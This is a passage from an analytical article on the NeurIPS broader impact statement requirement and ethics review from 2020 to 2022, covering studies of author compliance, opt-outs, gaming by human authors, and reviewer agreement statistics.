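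An earlier British experiment gave reason for doubt about such statements. A public research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any ethical concerns their work might raise and any environmental, health, societal or other impacts it might have. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and said in interviews that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

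Prunkl and colleagues thought NeurIPS statements could be vague, biased or speculative, and might falsely reassure readers. Authors who found writing them pointless might come to resent responsible research in general, and the community might split along political or institutional lines. A short section at the end of a paper could also suggest that ethics was an afterthought, or that individual researchers could settle ethical questions alone. Britain's national research funding body had dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout their proposals.

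Their suggested remedies fell into four groups:

- *Transparency*: organisers should explain the purpose of the statement, how reviewers will assess it and whether it can affect acceptance.
- *Guidance*: authors need examples, training and access to ethics experts, and reviewers need clear criteria.
- *Incentives*: conferences could make statements count in peer review, give prizes for good ones and encourage authors to cite them.
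- *Deliberation*: organisers should publish data on the results and let the community debate whether to continue.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Very detailed guidance can produce boilerplate, while too little leaves authors unsure what to write. Making statements count in peer review gives authors a reason to take them seriously, but it requires reviewers who can assess them consistently. Prunkl and colleagues noted that even institutional review boards, which have a narrower task, often reach different decisions on similar cases.

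Shared standards for handling ethical problems matter too. In 2015 the committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, debated a paper on internet censorship based on data collected through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. The committee eventually published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. It had noticed the problem, but the field had not agreed on how to handle it.

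Pressure from employers may be the hardest problem to solve. A company has commercial and legal reasons to stop its staff from describing in print how its technology could hurt people. Prunkl and colleagues could only suggest that the community look for ways to reduce that pressure. They were not hostile to the rule, since five of the six had also helped write the Centre's guide, but they thought the rule's success was "by no means guaranteed".

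### The December 2020 workshop

On 12 December 2020, researchers debated the requirement at *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, an online NeurIPS workshop organised by Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020). According to the organisers, some people saw the new rules as a crucial first step towards protecting those at risk of harm. Others worried that AI researchers were poorly placed to judge consequences, and that good ethical decisions needed other expertise and needed other people to be involved.

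The workshop had six panels (NeurIPS, 2020). In one, Hecht discussed ethical oversight in peer review with the philosopher Heather Douglas and Iason Gabriel, the conference's ethics advisor. A panel on language models included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, which had delayed releasing GPT-2, and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce, which had released CTRL immediately. The other panels covered harms from AI research, controversial applications, ways to anticipate risks, and the roles of funders, journals and companies.

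The organisers had also invited papers on alternatives to the statement, including review at the funding stage and ways for affected communities to shape research. Abuhamad and Rheault presented their survey there and proposed a prize for the best impact statement, along with workshops where authors could discuss their research with people from other disciplines.

Hullman heard supporters repeatedly call the requirement an experiment. She thought this was honest but unlikely to win researchers' trust, because authors could not tell what would count as success or what the conference would ask of them next. Littman had expected norms for the statements to develop over several conferences. The 2021 chairs considered views from the workshop and a survey of authors, and dropped the compulsory statement after one year.

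## What authors wrote, and how they complied, resisted or gamed the rule

The papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 are a large public record of how researchers responded to the rule. Two teams studied the published statements, a third read early versions of some of them, and a fourth asked researchers about their experience of writing one.

| Study | Method | Sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
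| Ashurst and colleagues | Counted words and opt-outs | All 1,898 accepted papers | Counts reveal little about quality |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Read statements and coded them by theme | 300 statements | Cannot show why authors wrote what they did |
| Abuhamad and Rheault | Online survey | 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper | Small and self-selected |
| Boyarskaya and colleagues | Read preprints for good and bad habits | 35 papers | Gives no figures for how common each habit was |

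### Length and opt-outs

The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few very long statements pulled up the average. The example statement in the NeurIPS FAQ had 191 words, somewhat more than most authors wrote.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted opt-outs. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had tried to answer, and they read the other 361 statements themselves. They classed 185 as opt-outs, or 10% of all papers.

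Ashurst and colleagues found 74 statements hard to classify. One author anticipated no ethical aspects beyond those "well understood by now", and one team wrote that its method "brings risk" without naming the risk. They counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of them and about 11% if they had counted them all. The 60-word cutoff may affect the rate more, since an author who took 80 words to explain why the question was irrelevant would count as having answered it.

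The opt-out rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject | Papers | Opt-outs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |

Surprisingly, three-quarters of theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they could opt out. Some presumably found the question worthwhile, and others may have thought a blank section would look bad to reviewers.

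The opt-out rate varied less by employer. It was 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for papers with both academic and company authors, and 7% for purely corporate ones, though the last figure represents only eight statements. Rates in North America, Europe and Asia ranged from 9% to 12%. Statements were longer in papers with only US affiliations (182 words) than in papers with only Chinese affiliations (135 words). Ashurst and colleagues suggested that attitudes to ethics might differ between the countries, but also that writing in English takes some authors more effort.

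Within applied research, statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, while those in language papers averaged 223, even without the longest statement of all. This difference is harder to explain, because computer vision includes face recognition, which had caused much of the controversy that led to the rule.

### From two words to 4,337

The shortest statements read "Not applicable". One was in Joong-Ho Won's *Proximity Operator of the Matrix Perspective Function and its Applications*. It's hard to object to this, since the paper's subject was mathematics.

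Other authors discussed only their own field. Vialard and colleagues wrote that their work is "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Some authors implied that the requirement didn't apply to them, then explained in detail how other researchers would benefit. Wang and colleagues wrote that if their method failed it might confuse researchers or engineers but "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Boyarskaya and colleagues considered this overconfident, since Wang and colleagues had considered only how failure would affect people like themselves.

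Some authors used the space to promote their work. Choromanski and colleagues suggested applying their method to robotics, a field that "has potential of revolutionizing technology in the unprecedented way". Boyarskaya and colleagues cited this as an example of confusing technical progress with a benefit to society. The quoted sentence doesn't mention who would benefit or whom a robot might injure or replace.

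Better answers connected a particular property of the method to particular people or decisions, so a reader could check the claim or act on it. Sharma and Kaul noted that their work could hurt people who earn money by labelling data on crowdsourcing sites. Pleiss and colleagues warned that a badly calibrated model, meaning one whose stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, could cause "poor risk management in high risk applications". They also warned that automated tuning might lead people to run searches that use a lot of computing power for tiny improvements.

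Boyarskaya and colleagues praised Hu and colleagues' statement for considering the effects on researchers, engineers and society separately. Its weakness was the claim that whether the work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users", which absolves the method's designers of responsibility.

At the other extreme, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) included a statement of 4,337 words, more than 25 times the average length. In the paper, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. Their statement focused on harms because they wanted to encourage others to study and reduce them, though they did not think the harms necessarily outweighed the benefits.

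Brown and colleagues continued the misuse monitoring that OpenAI had begun with GPT-2. They found fewer experiments by low- and medium-skilled attackers since 2019 and no successful deployments. Threat analysts told them that state-backed groups showed no discernible change in their operations. The team still expected researchers to build models reliable and steerable enough to interest such groups more.

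For its section on bias, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gave GPT-3 phrases such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely the model was to continue with male or female words. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Adding "competent" before the occupation nearly doubled the average tilt towards men on the paper's logarithmic scale, from 1.11 to 2.14, while adding "incompetent" barely changed it. The paper also compared the words that models of seven sizes produced when describing people of different races. The words for Black people had the most negative associations in five of the seven models.

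OpenAI's statement was closer to a second research paper than to the paragraph most authors wrote. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical questions it covered, and OpenAI could reuse its earlier work on who might misuse a language model. NeurIPS set no page limit, so a well-staffed company could write at this length, but it would be unfair to expect the same from two graduate students.

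### The harms authors knew about

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements and recorded both the subjects that authors raised and how they wrote about them, including how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. As Ashurst and colleagues report, they found these subjects most often:

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
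| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |

Most of these concerns were already research topics in machine learning. An author who raised robustness could often cite colleagues' papers and present it as a problem that better methods would solve. Job losses are different because a more accurate system may make them worse. Hecht and colleagues had used job losses as a leading example when they proposed the reform, but only about 18 of the 300 statements discussed labour.

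Later evidence from another field also suggests that researchers and the public worry about different things. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) introduced a collection of 1,580 ethics statements from two years of a leading language-processing conference, and surveyed laypeople and professionals. The laypeople put more emphasis on social and economic effects and on how people interact with machines. If the same was true at NeurIPS, a collection of its statements would be a good guide to the risks researchers recognised but not to those that mattered most to the public.

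Ashurst and colleagues used word counts to compare how much authors wrote about good and bad effects. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements, an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" appeared in 80%, an average of 3.6 times. The gap was proportionally wider for "strength" and "limitation", which appeared 1.3 and 0.6 times per statement.

These counts are crude, as their authors acknowledged. They can miss a statement that a method could be used in hospitals, which is probably meant as a benefit, or a warning that a government might use it to find dissidents, because neither needs a synonym for "positive" or "negative". The evidence for a bias towards benefits is stronger because Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading rather than counting. They found authors who left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned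 them only briefly.

Length is also an unreliable measure of effort or quality. A 40-word warning about a specific fraud may help readers more than 300 words on the promise of robotics.

Boyarskaya and colleagues described habits that word counts would miss. Some authors treated harm as something that happens only in war or a disaster, and overlooked harm to individuals. Some blamed any problem on biased data or malicious users. Authors working on fairness or on defending systems against attack sometimes assumed that such work could only do good. Others argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, even when the two had little to do with each other.

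The sample of 35 was small because the team could use only papers whose authors had posted them online before the workshop deadline in 2020. Authors who post early may differ from the rest, and some may have changed their statements before final publication. The study is therefore useful for recognising these habits but not for estimating how many authors had them.

### How authors went about it

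Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, advertised an anonymous questionnaire on social media and in researchers' email lists and chat groups. About 72% of the 50 respondents were academics, and graduate students were the largest group.

Of the 37 who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, 31 wrote the statement with their co-authors, without outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and Ashurst and colleagues report that just under half spent less than an hour. Almost half said writing it was not challenging.

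More than 75% of submitters believed the statements had no influence on the decision about their paper. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, but 43% were confident or very confident that theirs was. These two answers are compatible if submitters assumed that any reasonable paragraph would pass.

Comments from survey respondents ranged from approval to contempt. One supporter said the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Another respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." A third wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements, and guidelines were the next most popular choice.

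The survey is the only one of the four studies that asked authors about their experience, but its sample was so small that each person who submitted a paper accounts for almost three percentage points. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Successful authors also seem to have been overrepresented, since most respondents who spent under an hour on their statement had a paper accepted, while NeurIPS accepted only 20% of submissions that year. The researchers did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general.

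### Compliance, resistance and gaming

The same short statement can come from an author who is cooperating, one who is protesting or one who is hiding something. The differences are as follows:

- *Compliance*: the author tries to answer the question or uses an exemption that the conference offered. The answer may still be poor.
- *Open resistance*: the author refuses or objects, and lets other people see it.
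- *Gaming*: the author meets the letter of the rule while avoiding its purpose, for example by discussing a minor risk to keep attention away from a serious one.

By this definition, most authors at least appeared to comply, since nine in ten wrote something that Ashurst and colleagues accepted as an attempt. Many of the others were theorists using their exemption. One team closely followed the four prompts in the NeurIPS template. A conscientious person might do the same with so little guidance, though it may look mechanical.

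Open objections to the rule were fairly common in discussion. Some survey respondents called it a burden or a "bureaucratic constraint", and researchers complained on social media. After Ofer posted the rule on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in AI safety, one reader called it "wokeness gone wild".

Authors showed much less resistance in the papers themselves. The clearest sign would be an opt-out by someone doing applied work, which the FAQ did not exempt. The opt-out rates for applications and social aspects imply fewer than ten such papers in all. Even these authors may have been relying on the template's looser exemption rather than protesting. Most people who disliked the rule seem to have written a paragraph anyway.

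Gaming is much harder to count than open resistance because it works only if nobody notices. To identify it, an outsider has to know what the author knew but chose not to write.

Suppose a team builds software that predicts which employees are about to resign. The team says in its statement that training the model uses electricity and that wrong predictions might inconvenience managers, but it doesn't mention that a company could use the predictions to deny people promotions. The team may have been gaming the rule, perhaps because a sponsor had asked for that use. But it may also have thought the section was about the research's immediate effects, or written the statement twenty minutes before the deadline. Or it may have expected managers to use the predictions only to offer people better pay.

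The text would be identical in every case, so one would need other evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gaming | Drafts or emails show that the authors discussed a serious risk and removed it, or they become more candid once reviewers have no power over them |
| Confusion | The authors answer a different question, such as whether others can reproduce the work, and improve when given examples |
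| Haste | The authors wrote the statement at the last minute, and write better ones when it is due earlier |
| Honest belief | The authors say the same in a confidential interview, even after someone describes possible harms |

There is good evidence that some authors were confused by the rule in 2020. Some discussed reproducibility, some considered only entirely new effects, and one team considered only effects in roughly the next six months. Survey respondents' requests for examples also suggest confusion. There is fair evidence that some authors rushed, since many respondents spent less than two hours on the task, although a theorist might not need longer.

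Authors may also have believed what they wrote. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports interviews in which researchers discussed the ideas of humanness they had built into their technology. A majority, 12 people, still thought their work would not affect how other researchers or users see human communication. They had no paper at stake in the interview, though some may have wanted to protect their reputations. The question was also narrower than the one NeurIPS asked.

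An author can sincerely overlook a risk. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of general-purpose sentiment-detection programs, which researchers first developed to analyse product reviews but people later used to predict whether someone was suicidal. A researcher working on product reviews might honestly have seen no serious risk. Punishing such authors as though they had lied would not improve their foresight, which is a reason to give them better help instead.

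None of the four studies could have detected whether authors gamed the rule, so their failure to identify any cases doesn't show that gaming was rare. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that authors might concentrate on minor risks or on those that didn't threaten their employers, but they had no evidence about what authors had left out.

### Why a brief, bland statement was the safe choice

The rule gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statement and promised not to reject a paper solely because its statement was bad. A team that spent a week interviewing people whom its system might affect could expect the same result as a team that spent half an hour on the statement. The interviews would also take time away from experiments, which reviewers rewarded.

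Candour could even work against authors, since it might prompt an ethics review, as Hullman had warned. An author who expected this would do best to write enough to look cooperative but nothing alarming. Authors at companies also had to consider their employers, and 39% of accepted papers had at least one company affiliation. Companies had a slightly lower opt-out rate, but this doesn't show that they were more open, because leaving the section blank would have drawn attention to a company that wanted to hide a problem.

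The unlimited space for statements helped only people who already wanted to say more.

One reader of Ofer's post wrote, "Goodhart's Law poised to strike," referring to the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If a conference checks only that a paper has an ethics section, authors will include one without necessarily thinking about the ethics of their work. One survey respondent similarly expected the statements to become a formality as authors looked to previous years' papers for "inspiration".

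Jessica Hullman (2024), who had helped Nanayakkara analyse the statements, recalled in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that many were "fairly vacuous", using words like "privacy" and "fairness" without really engaging with research on either. She also saw a contradiction in the policy, because its supporters said that consequences were hard to foresee yet expected people who had never studied them to describe them well.

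Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite existing criticism. Authors already know how to find and summarise other people's research, and critics have less reason than authors to play down harms. A commenter replied that authors would copy the same few citations from each other, including bad ones, and that this would be worse than harmless padding. This objection is serious for papers that reviewers only skim, but reviewers can more easily check whether a citation is relevant than judge whether an author has been candid.

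The incentive problem extends beyond NeurIPS. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that AI music researchers often wrote no ethics statement, and that many of those who wrote one did not engage with the implications of their work.

### Missing papers and better tests

Everything known about the content of the final statements comes from accepted papers, so about 80% of the authors' original answers are missing. If careless researchers tend to write both weak papers and weak statements, the true opt-out rate was above 10%. Any paper that reviewers rejected over an ethical problem is missing too, although its statement might be among the most informative. Abuhamad and Rheault's survey was open to researchers whose papers were rejected, but it's far too small to make up for the missing statements.

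Researchers don't seem to have reanalysed the 2020 statements in 2025 or 2026, even though Ashurst and colleagues made their whole dataset public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tried a more revealing method at a different conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers, so the team could look for papers that reviewers had flagged for an ethical problem and see what the authors did when they later released a new version.

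They identified 446 such papers and compared the versions by hand. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the problem, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they described it. Only 76, or 17%, had changed the methods or procedures in question, for example by removing information that identified people or obtaining consent.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete reviews for 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version after the paper was rejected, as one would expect if they were gaming the process.

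The study isn't conclusive. Some authors may have made a promise sincerely and then run out of time or money, and others may never have accepted the criticism. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, and one of them compared peer review to a "coin flip". The team also couldn't count researchers who had abandoned a project because of an ethical objection, so it may have underestimated how often reviewers changed someone's mind. Finally, the study examined how authors respond to a specific complaint, not how they write a statement before anyone has complained.

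Researchers could try something similar with the 2020 statements by comparing early preprints with the final papers. If authors added serious risks after NeurIPS accepted their work, they might have omitted those risks earlier for fear of the reviewers. If they added nothing, the evidence would be weaker, because an author hiding a risk from an employer or the public would have the same reason to hide it after acceptance.

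A conference could get a clearer answer by telling a random half of its authors that reviewers would see their statements, and the other half that nobody would read them until after the decisions. If the second group disclosed more serious risks, fear of reviewers had been keeping authors quiet. If both groups wrote the same bland paragraphs, the conference should look at haste, confusion or pressure from employers instead. NeurIPS gave authors conflicting information on this point in 2020, but not at random, so nobody can use that year's statements to answer the question.

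## Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible harms of their own work in a broader impact statement. It also introduced ethics review that year, which let other people object to the work itself. NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year but was still recruiting ethics reviewers in 2026.

The table shows how the process changed in its first three years. Programme chairs run the selection of papers, and senior area chairs supervise the area chairs.

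| Year | Ethics reviewers | Papers | Reported outcomes | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted | Programme chairs and senior area chairs |
| 2021 | 105 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted | Programme chairs, after deliberating with the ethics review chairs |
| 2022 | 128 | 419 flagged, plus 81 in a separate track for datasets | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers | Chairs of the track |

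### Who could reject a paper in 2020

In 2020 the NeurIPS review form had a yes-or-no question about whether a submission raised ethical concerns. The examples NeurIPS gave reviewers included work that could "create or reinforce unfair bias" and work whose main purpose was harm. Reviewers who answered yes had to explain briefly, but they were not supposed to let the concern affect their score. If the area chair shared the concern and the paper had strong technical reviews, ethics reviewers assessed it. They assessed 13 of that year's 9,467 submissions.

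The programme chairs rejected four of the 13 papers and conditionally accepted seven, according to their account quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The other two presumably passed without conditions. Some authors had to discuss risks and remedies more clearly in their broader impact section. Others had to change the work, for example by removing a problematic dataset. The area chair would then check the final version.

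Official statements gave different impressions of whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. NeurIPS said in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely over its impact statement, and Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that reviewers and area chairs would judge only technical contributions. But in the call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject even scientifically good papers on ethical grounds. This provision was already in the call by 24 February, months before the deadline, when Ofer (2020) quoted it in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

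The official texts are consistent, because the FAQ was about badly written impact statements and the call was about the research itself. A good paper could be accepted with two careless sentences on its impact, but could be rejected over the data it used even if its statement was excellent. Ethical concerns alone could therefore lead to rejection, and apparently did in four cases, since ethics reviewers saw only papers with strong technical reviews.

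It's less clear how much power the ethics reviewers had. Littman had said that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from them. But the programme chairs later described a joint assessment with the original reviewers, the area chair and the senior area chair, which sounds more like expert advice than a veto.

### Fortnow's objection to unstated criteria

Fortnow had himself suggested an ethics board for theoretical computer science in 2014, mainly to handle plagiarism and disputes over credit. But he objected that outsiders could not tell why NeurIPS had rejected the four papers. The authors might have broken professional rules or unknowingly used biased data, which he considered legitimate reasons for rejection. But he saw "a fine line" between that and rejecting papers because someone dislikes their results or research questions.

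In 2021, NeurIPS published ethics guidelines and acknowledged that authors had previously had no public account of what counted as an ethical problem. The committee that drafted the guidelines included machine learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and two legal scholars. It started from guidance that NeurIPS had given its ethics reviewers in 2020, which authors could not read.

One part of the guidelines covered possible harm to society, such as whether a method could directly help to injure living beings or cause serious environmental damage. The other covered research practice, including whether data identified individuals or encoded bias against a protected group. Authors could now see which subjects might raise ethical concerns, but not how much risk was unacceptable. NeurIPS also kept reviews of rejected papers private unless the papers' authors chose to release them, so outsiders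 still had little chance of checking a rejection.

### Domingos's objection about ideology

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, objected to ethics review altogether. In December 2020 he tweeted that it was "alarming" for NeurIPS to reject papers after ethics reviews. In a tweet that GeekWire quoted, he asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" He also asked since when scientific conferences had policed the ethics of technical papers.

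Domingos developed the argument in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator Australia, 2020). He wrote that machine learning algorithms are essentially mathematical formulas with no knowledge of race or gender, so they cannot be racist or sexist. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of some group, which makes the algorithm perform worse. A lender might have to turn down better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women. If he was right, a rule against "unfair bias" would let ethics reviewers reject sound papers for political reasons.

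The statistician Andrew Gelman thought this was partly right. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), he argued that Domingos's example, the formula *ax* + *b*, may itself be neutral, but if *x* is biased, the result will be too.

Suppose a lender calculates a credit score as 2*x* + 10, where *x* comes from records that rate women five points too low. Women's scores will then be ten points too low, although the formula treats everyone alike. If the lender knew the size of the error, it could add five points to *x* for women and remove the bias. If it guessed 12 points instead, women's scores would be 14 points too high, a bigger error than the original. Gelman accepted that debiasing can make things worse in this way. But he saw no reason for Domingos's confidence that existing algorithms for credit or parole were unbiased, since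 people had chosen their structure and inputs.

Other replies were more about who should judge research. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, said that critics like Domingos dismissed qualitative methods because they lacked the skills to use them, and insisted that such methods are rigorous. The leaders of Domingos's former school wrote that potential harm does not necessarily cancel the value of research, but that no researcher should be excused from considering it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of research, but agreed with Domingos that online attacks were discouraging free debate.

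None of these replies explained how NeurIPS would prevent ideological bias. The guidelines helped a little by making the criteria public. In them, NeurIPS also said that disagreement about the severity of ethical problems was natural and could be productive. That is reasonable when reviewers give advice, but less reassuring when they decide whether to reject a paper. Nobody seems to have measured the reviewers' politics, so there is no direct evidence for or against Domingos's suspicion. However, the 2021 chairs published figures on whether different reviewers reached the same conclusions.

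### Ethics review for every flagged paper

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped limiting ethics review to papers likely to be accepted. The chairs said the process was primarily educational, so researchers with weak papers should benefit too. Bengio and colleagues, who ran it, recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. Software assigned two reviewers to each flagged paper according to the type of concern, and each reviewer had four or five papers on average.

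Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%) for ethics review. Ethics reviewers could not start until those reviewers had finished, so they worked while authors were answering the first reviews. Authors could see immediately whether someone had flagged their paper, but had to wait for the explanation. They replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

When a concern was serious, the programme chairs and ethics review chairs discussed it and consulted the ethics reviewers about possible conditions for acceptance. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually received final acceptance. The programme chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. The separate Datasets and Benchmarks track, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds.

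NeurIPS flagged about 20 times as many papers in 2021 as it had reviewed for ethics in 2020, but it rejected fewer on ethical grounds. Most authors whose papers were flagged received advice. Only 16% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, but the flags may not have caused the difference. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented.

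### What reviewers flagged and what they found

Reviewers chose from seven categories of concern in 2021. The middle column shows how many of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in each category, and some had expertise in more than one.

| Category | Ethics reviewers with expertise | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact, such as human rights concerns | 47 | 52 |
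| Privacy and security, including consent | 34 | 51 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 24 | 47 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Responsible research practice, such as documentation | 45 | 30 |
| Legal compliance, such as copyright | 13 | 28 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 |

Only the top category in the table was clearly about downstream consequences. Most of the others were largely about how the team had done or reported the work, although a concern about bias or privacy could be about either. NeurIPS had set up ethics review alongside a statement on consequences for society, but reviewers also used the review to enforce older standards of research ethics and integrity. The chairs later said that plagiarism should not have been on the list because the programme chairs were supposed to handle it.

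The ethics reviewers' expertise did not match demand well. Almost nine in ten knew about fairness, but only 34 papers needed that expertise. The 13 reviewers with legal knowledge shared 28 papers.

Ethics reviewers often found that authors had said too little about an obvious risk. Some had built systems for generating text, faces or voices without considering disinformation, and others had worked on recognising faces or voices without discussing surveillance. A few papers uncritically promoted harmful uses such as police profiling.

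There were also problems with data and with the treatment of people. Some teams had collected personal information without regard for consent, seemed to have exploited crowdworkers, or had not consulted an institutional review board when they clearly should have. Some still used datasets, such as Tiny Images, that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others described how to attack a publicly deployed system without properly warning the organisation responsible, which broke the rules of coordinated disclosure.

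Ethics reviewers usually asked for a fuller discussion of the problem. In other cases they recommended further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the code. Limiting access to code is a form of restricted release, so ethics review could occasionally affect what a team released as well as what it wrote.

Ordinary reviewers missed some of these papers. Late in the process, the programme chairs searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for words related to surveillance and biometric data, and found more cases. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches earlier. They work well for datasets with distinctive names, but won't find a kind of misuse that nobody has thought to list.

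### Two committees rarely flagged the same paper

An experiment on peer review in general showed that ethics flags were unreliable. In 2021 the programme chairs secretly copied about 10% of submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 copied papers still under consideration when authors received their first reviews. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

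| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First committee flagged** | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| **First committee did not flag** | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| **Total** | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 23 × 22 ÷ 882 = 0.57 papers. They agreed on three, about five times as many, and an overlap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The flags therefore contained some information. When one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too rose from about 2.5% to 13%. Still, a second committee would not have flagged about seven in eight of the papers that the first one flagged.

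The committees made the same choice on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, only slightly more than the 95.0% that random flagging at the same rates would have produced. Chance agreement is this high because nearly all papers got no flag from either committee.

Acceptance decisions were more consistent than ethics flags. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of papers, about a third less than the 35.1% expected from random decisions. They disagreed about ethics flags in 39 cases, only 11% less than the roughly 44 expected by chance. Even acceptance was quite arbitrary, since about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again.

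These calculations depend on an overlap of three papers. If we treat the first committee's 23 flagged papers as a random sample, the true chance of a matching flag could plausibly be from about 3% to 34%. Even at 34%, committees would usually disagree about which papers to flag.

One reason is that 97% of the papers flagged that year were flagged by only one reviewer. A paper's chance of ethics review therefore depended heavily on whether it happened to reach a reviewer who was concerned.

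Nishi and colleagues read the full reviews of 25 papers submitted to ICLR and found that, in most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. An author can benefit from this inconsistency by submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues recommended that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the problem without revealing the earlier verdict to the ordinary reviewers.

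NeurIPS had already done something similar in 2020, when authors had to declare whether another conference or journal had rejected the paper within the past year, and summarise what they had changed. Extending this to ethics flags would make it harder to escape a valid concern, but it would also carry mistaken flags over to later submissions. It would be fairer to pass on only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

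### Ethics reviewers agreed about three-quarters of the time

Bengio and colleagues also reported how often the ethics reviewers disagreed with each other. For 61% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer said there was no ethical issue. In 58% of those cases the other reviewer agreed, and in 42% the other reviewer thought there was an issue. This is enough to work out the overall rate of agreement:

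| Verdict | Calculation | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no issue | 61% × 58% | 35% |
| One found an issue and the other did not | 61% × 42% | 26% |
| Both found an issue | 100% − 61% | 39% |

The two ethics reviewers agreed on about 74% of papers. They gave each verdict about half the time, so chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. Their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect, much better than that of the ordinary reviewers who flagged papers. The tasks were different, however, because the ethics reviewers were judging papers that someone had already picked out.

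These figures give some support to Chowdhury's claim that ethical assessment can be rigorous. They don't settle the question of ideology, because reviewers who share a bias would also agree with each other. In about a third of flagged papers, neither specialist saw a problem.

Reviewers had more trouble judging whether authors had dealt with a problem. For 82% of papers, at least one ethics reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer said they had acknowledged it adequately. The same method shows agreement on about 65% of papers, compared with 54% expected by chance.

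This second result is harder to trust because the answers are inconsistent. If both reviewers found no issue in 35% of papers, and at least one reported an unacknowledged issue in 82%, these groups must overlap by at least 17% of papers. In those cases, at least one reviewer said the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue, even though neither reviewer had found one. Perhaps some reviewers ticked the box because there was nothing to acknowledge.

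Ethics reviewers had to work fast. They did not have to read whole papers, but many found they couldn't judge the authors' answers without doing so. In *Examining responsibility and deliberation*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) later studied discussions from that year's reviews.

### Unexplained flags and risky datasets in 2022

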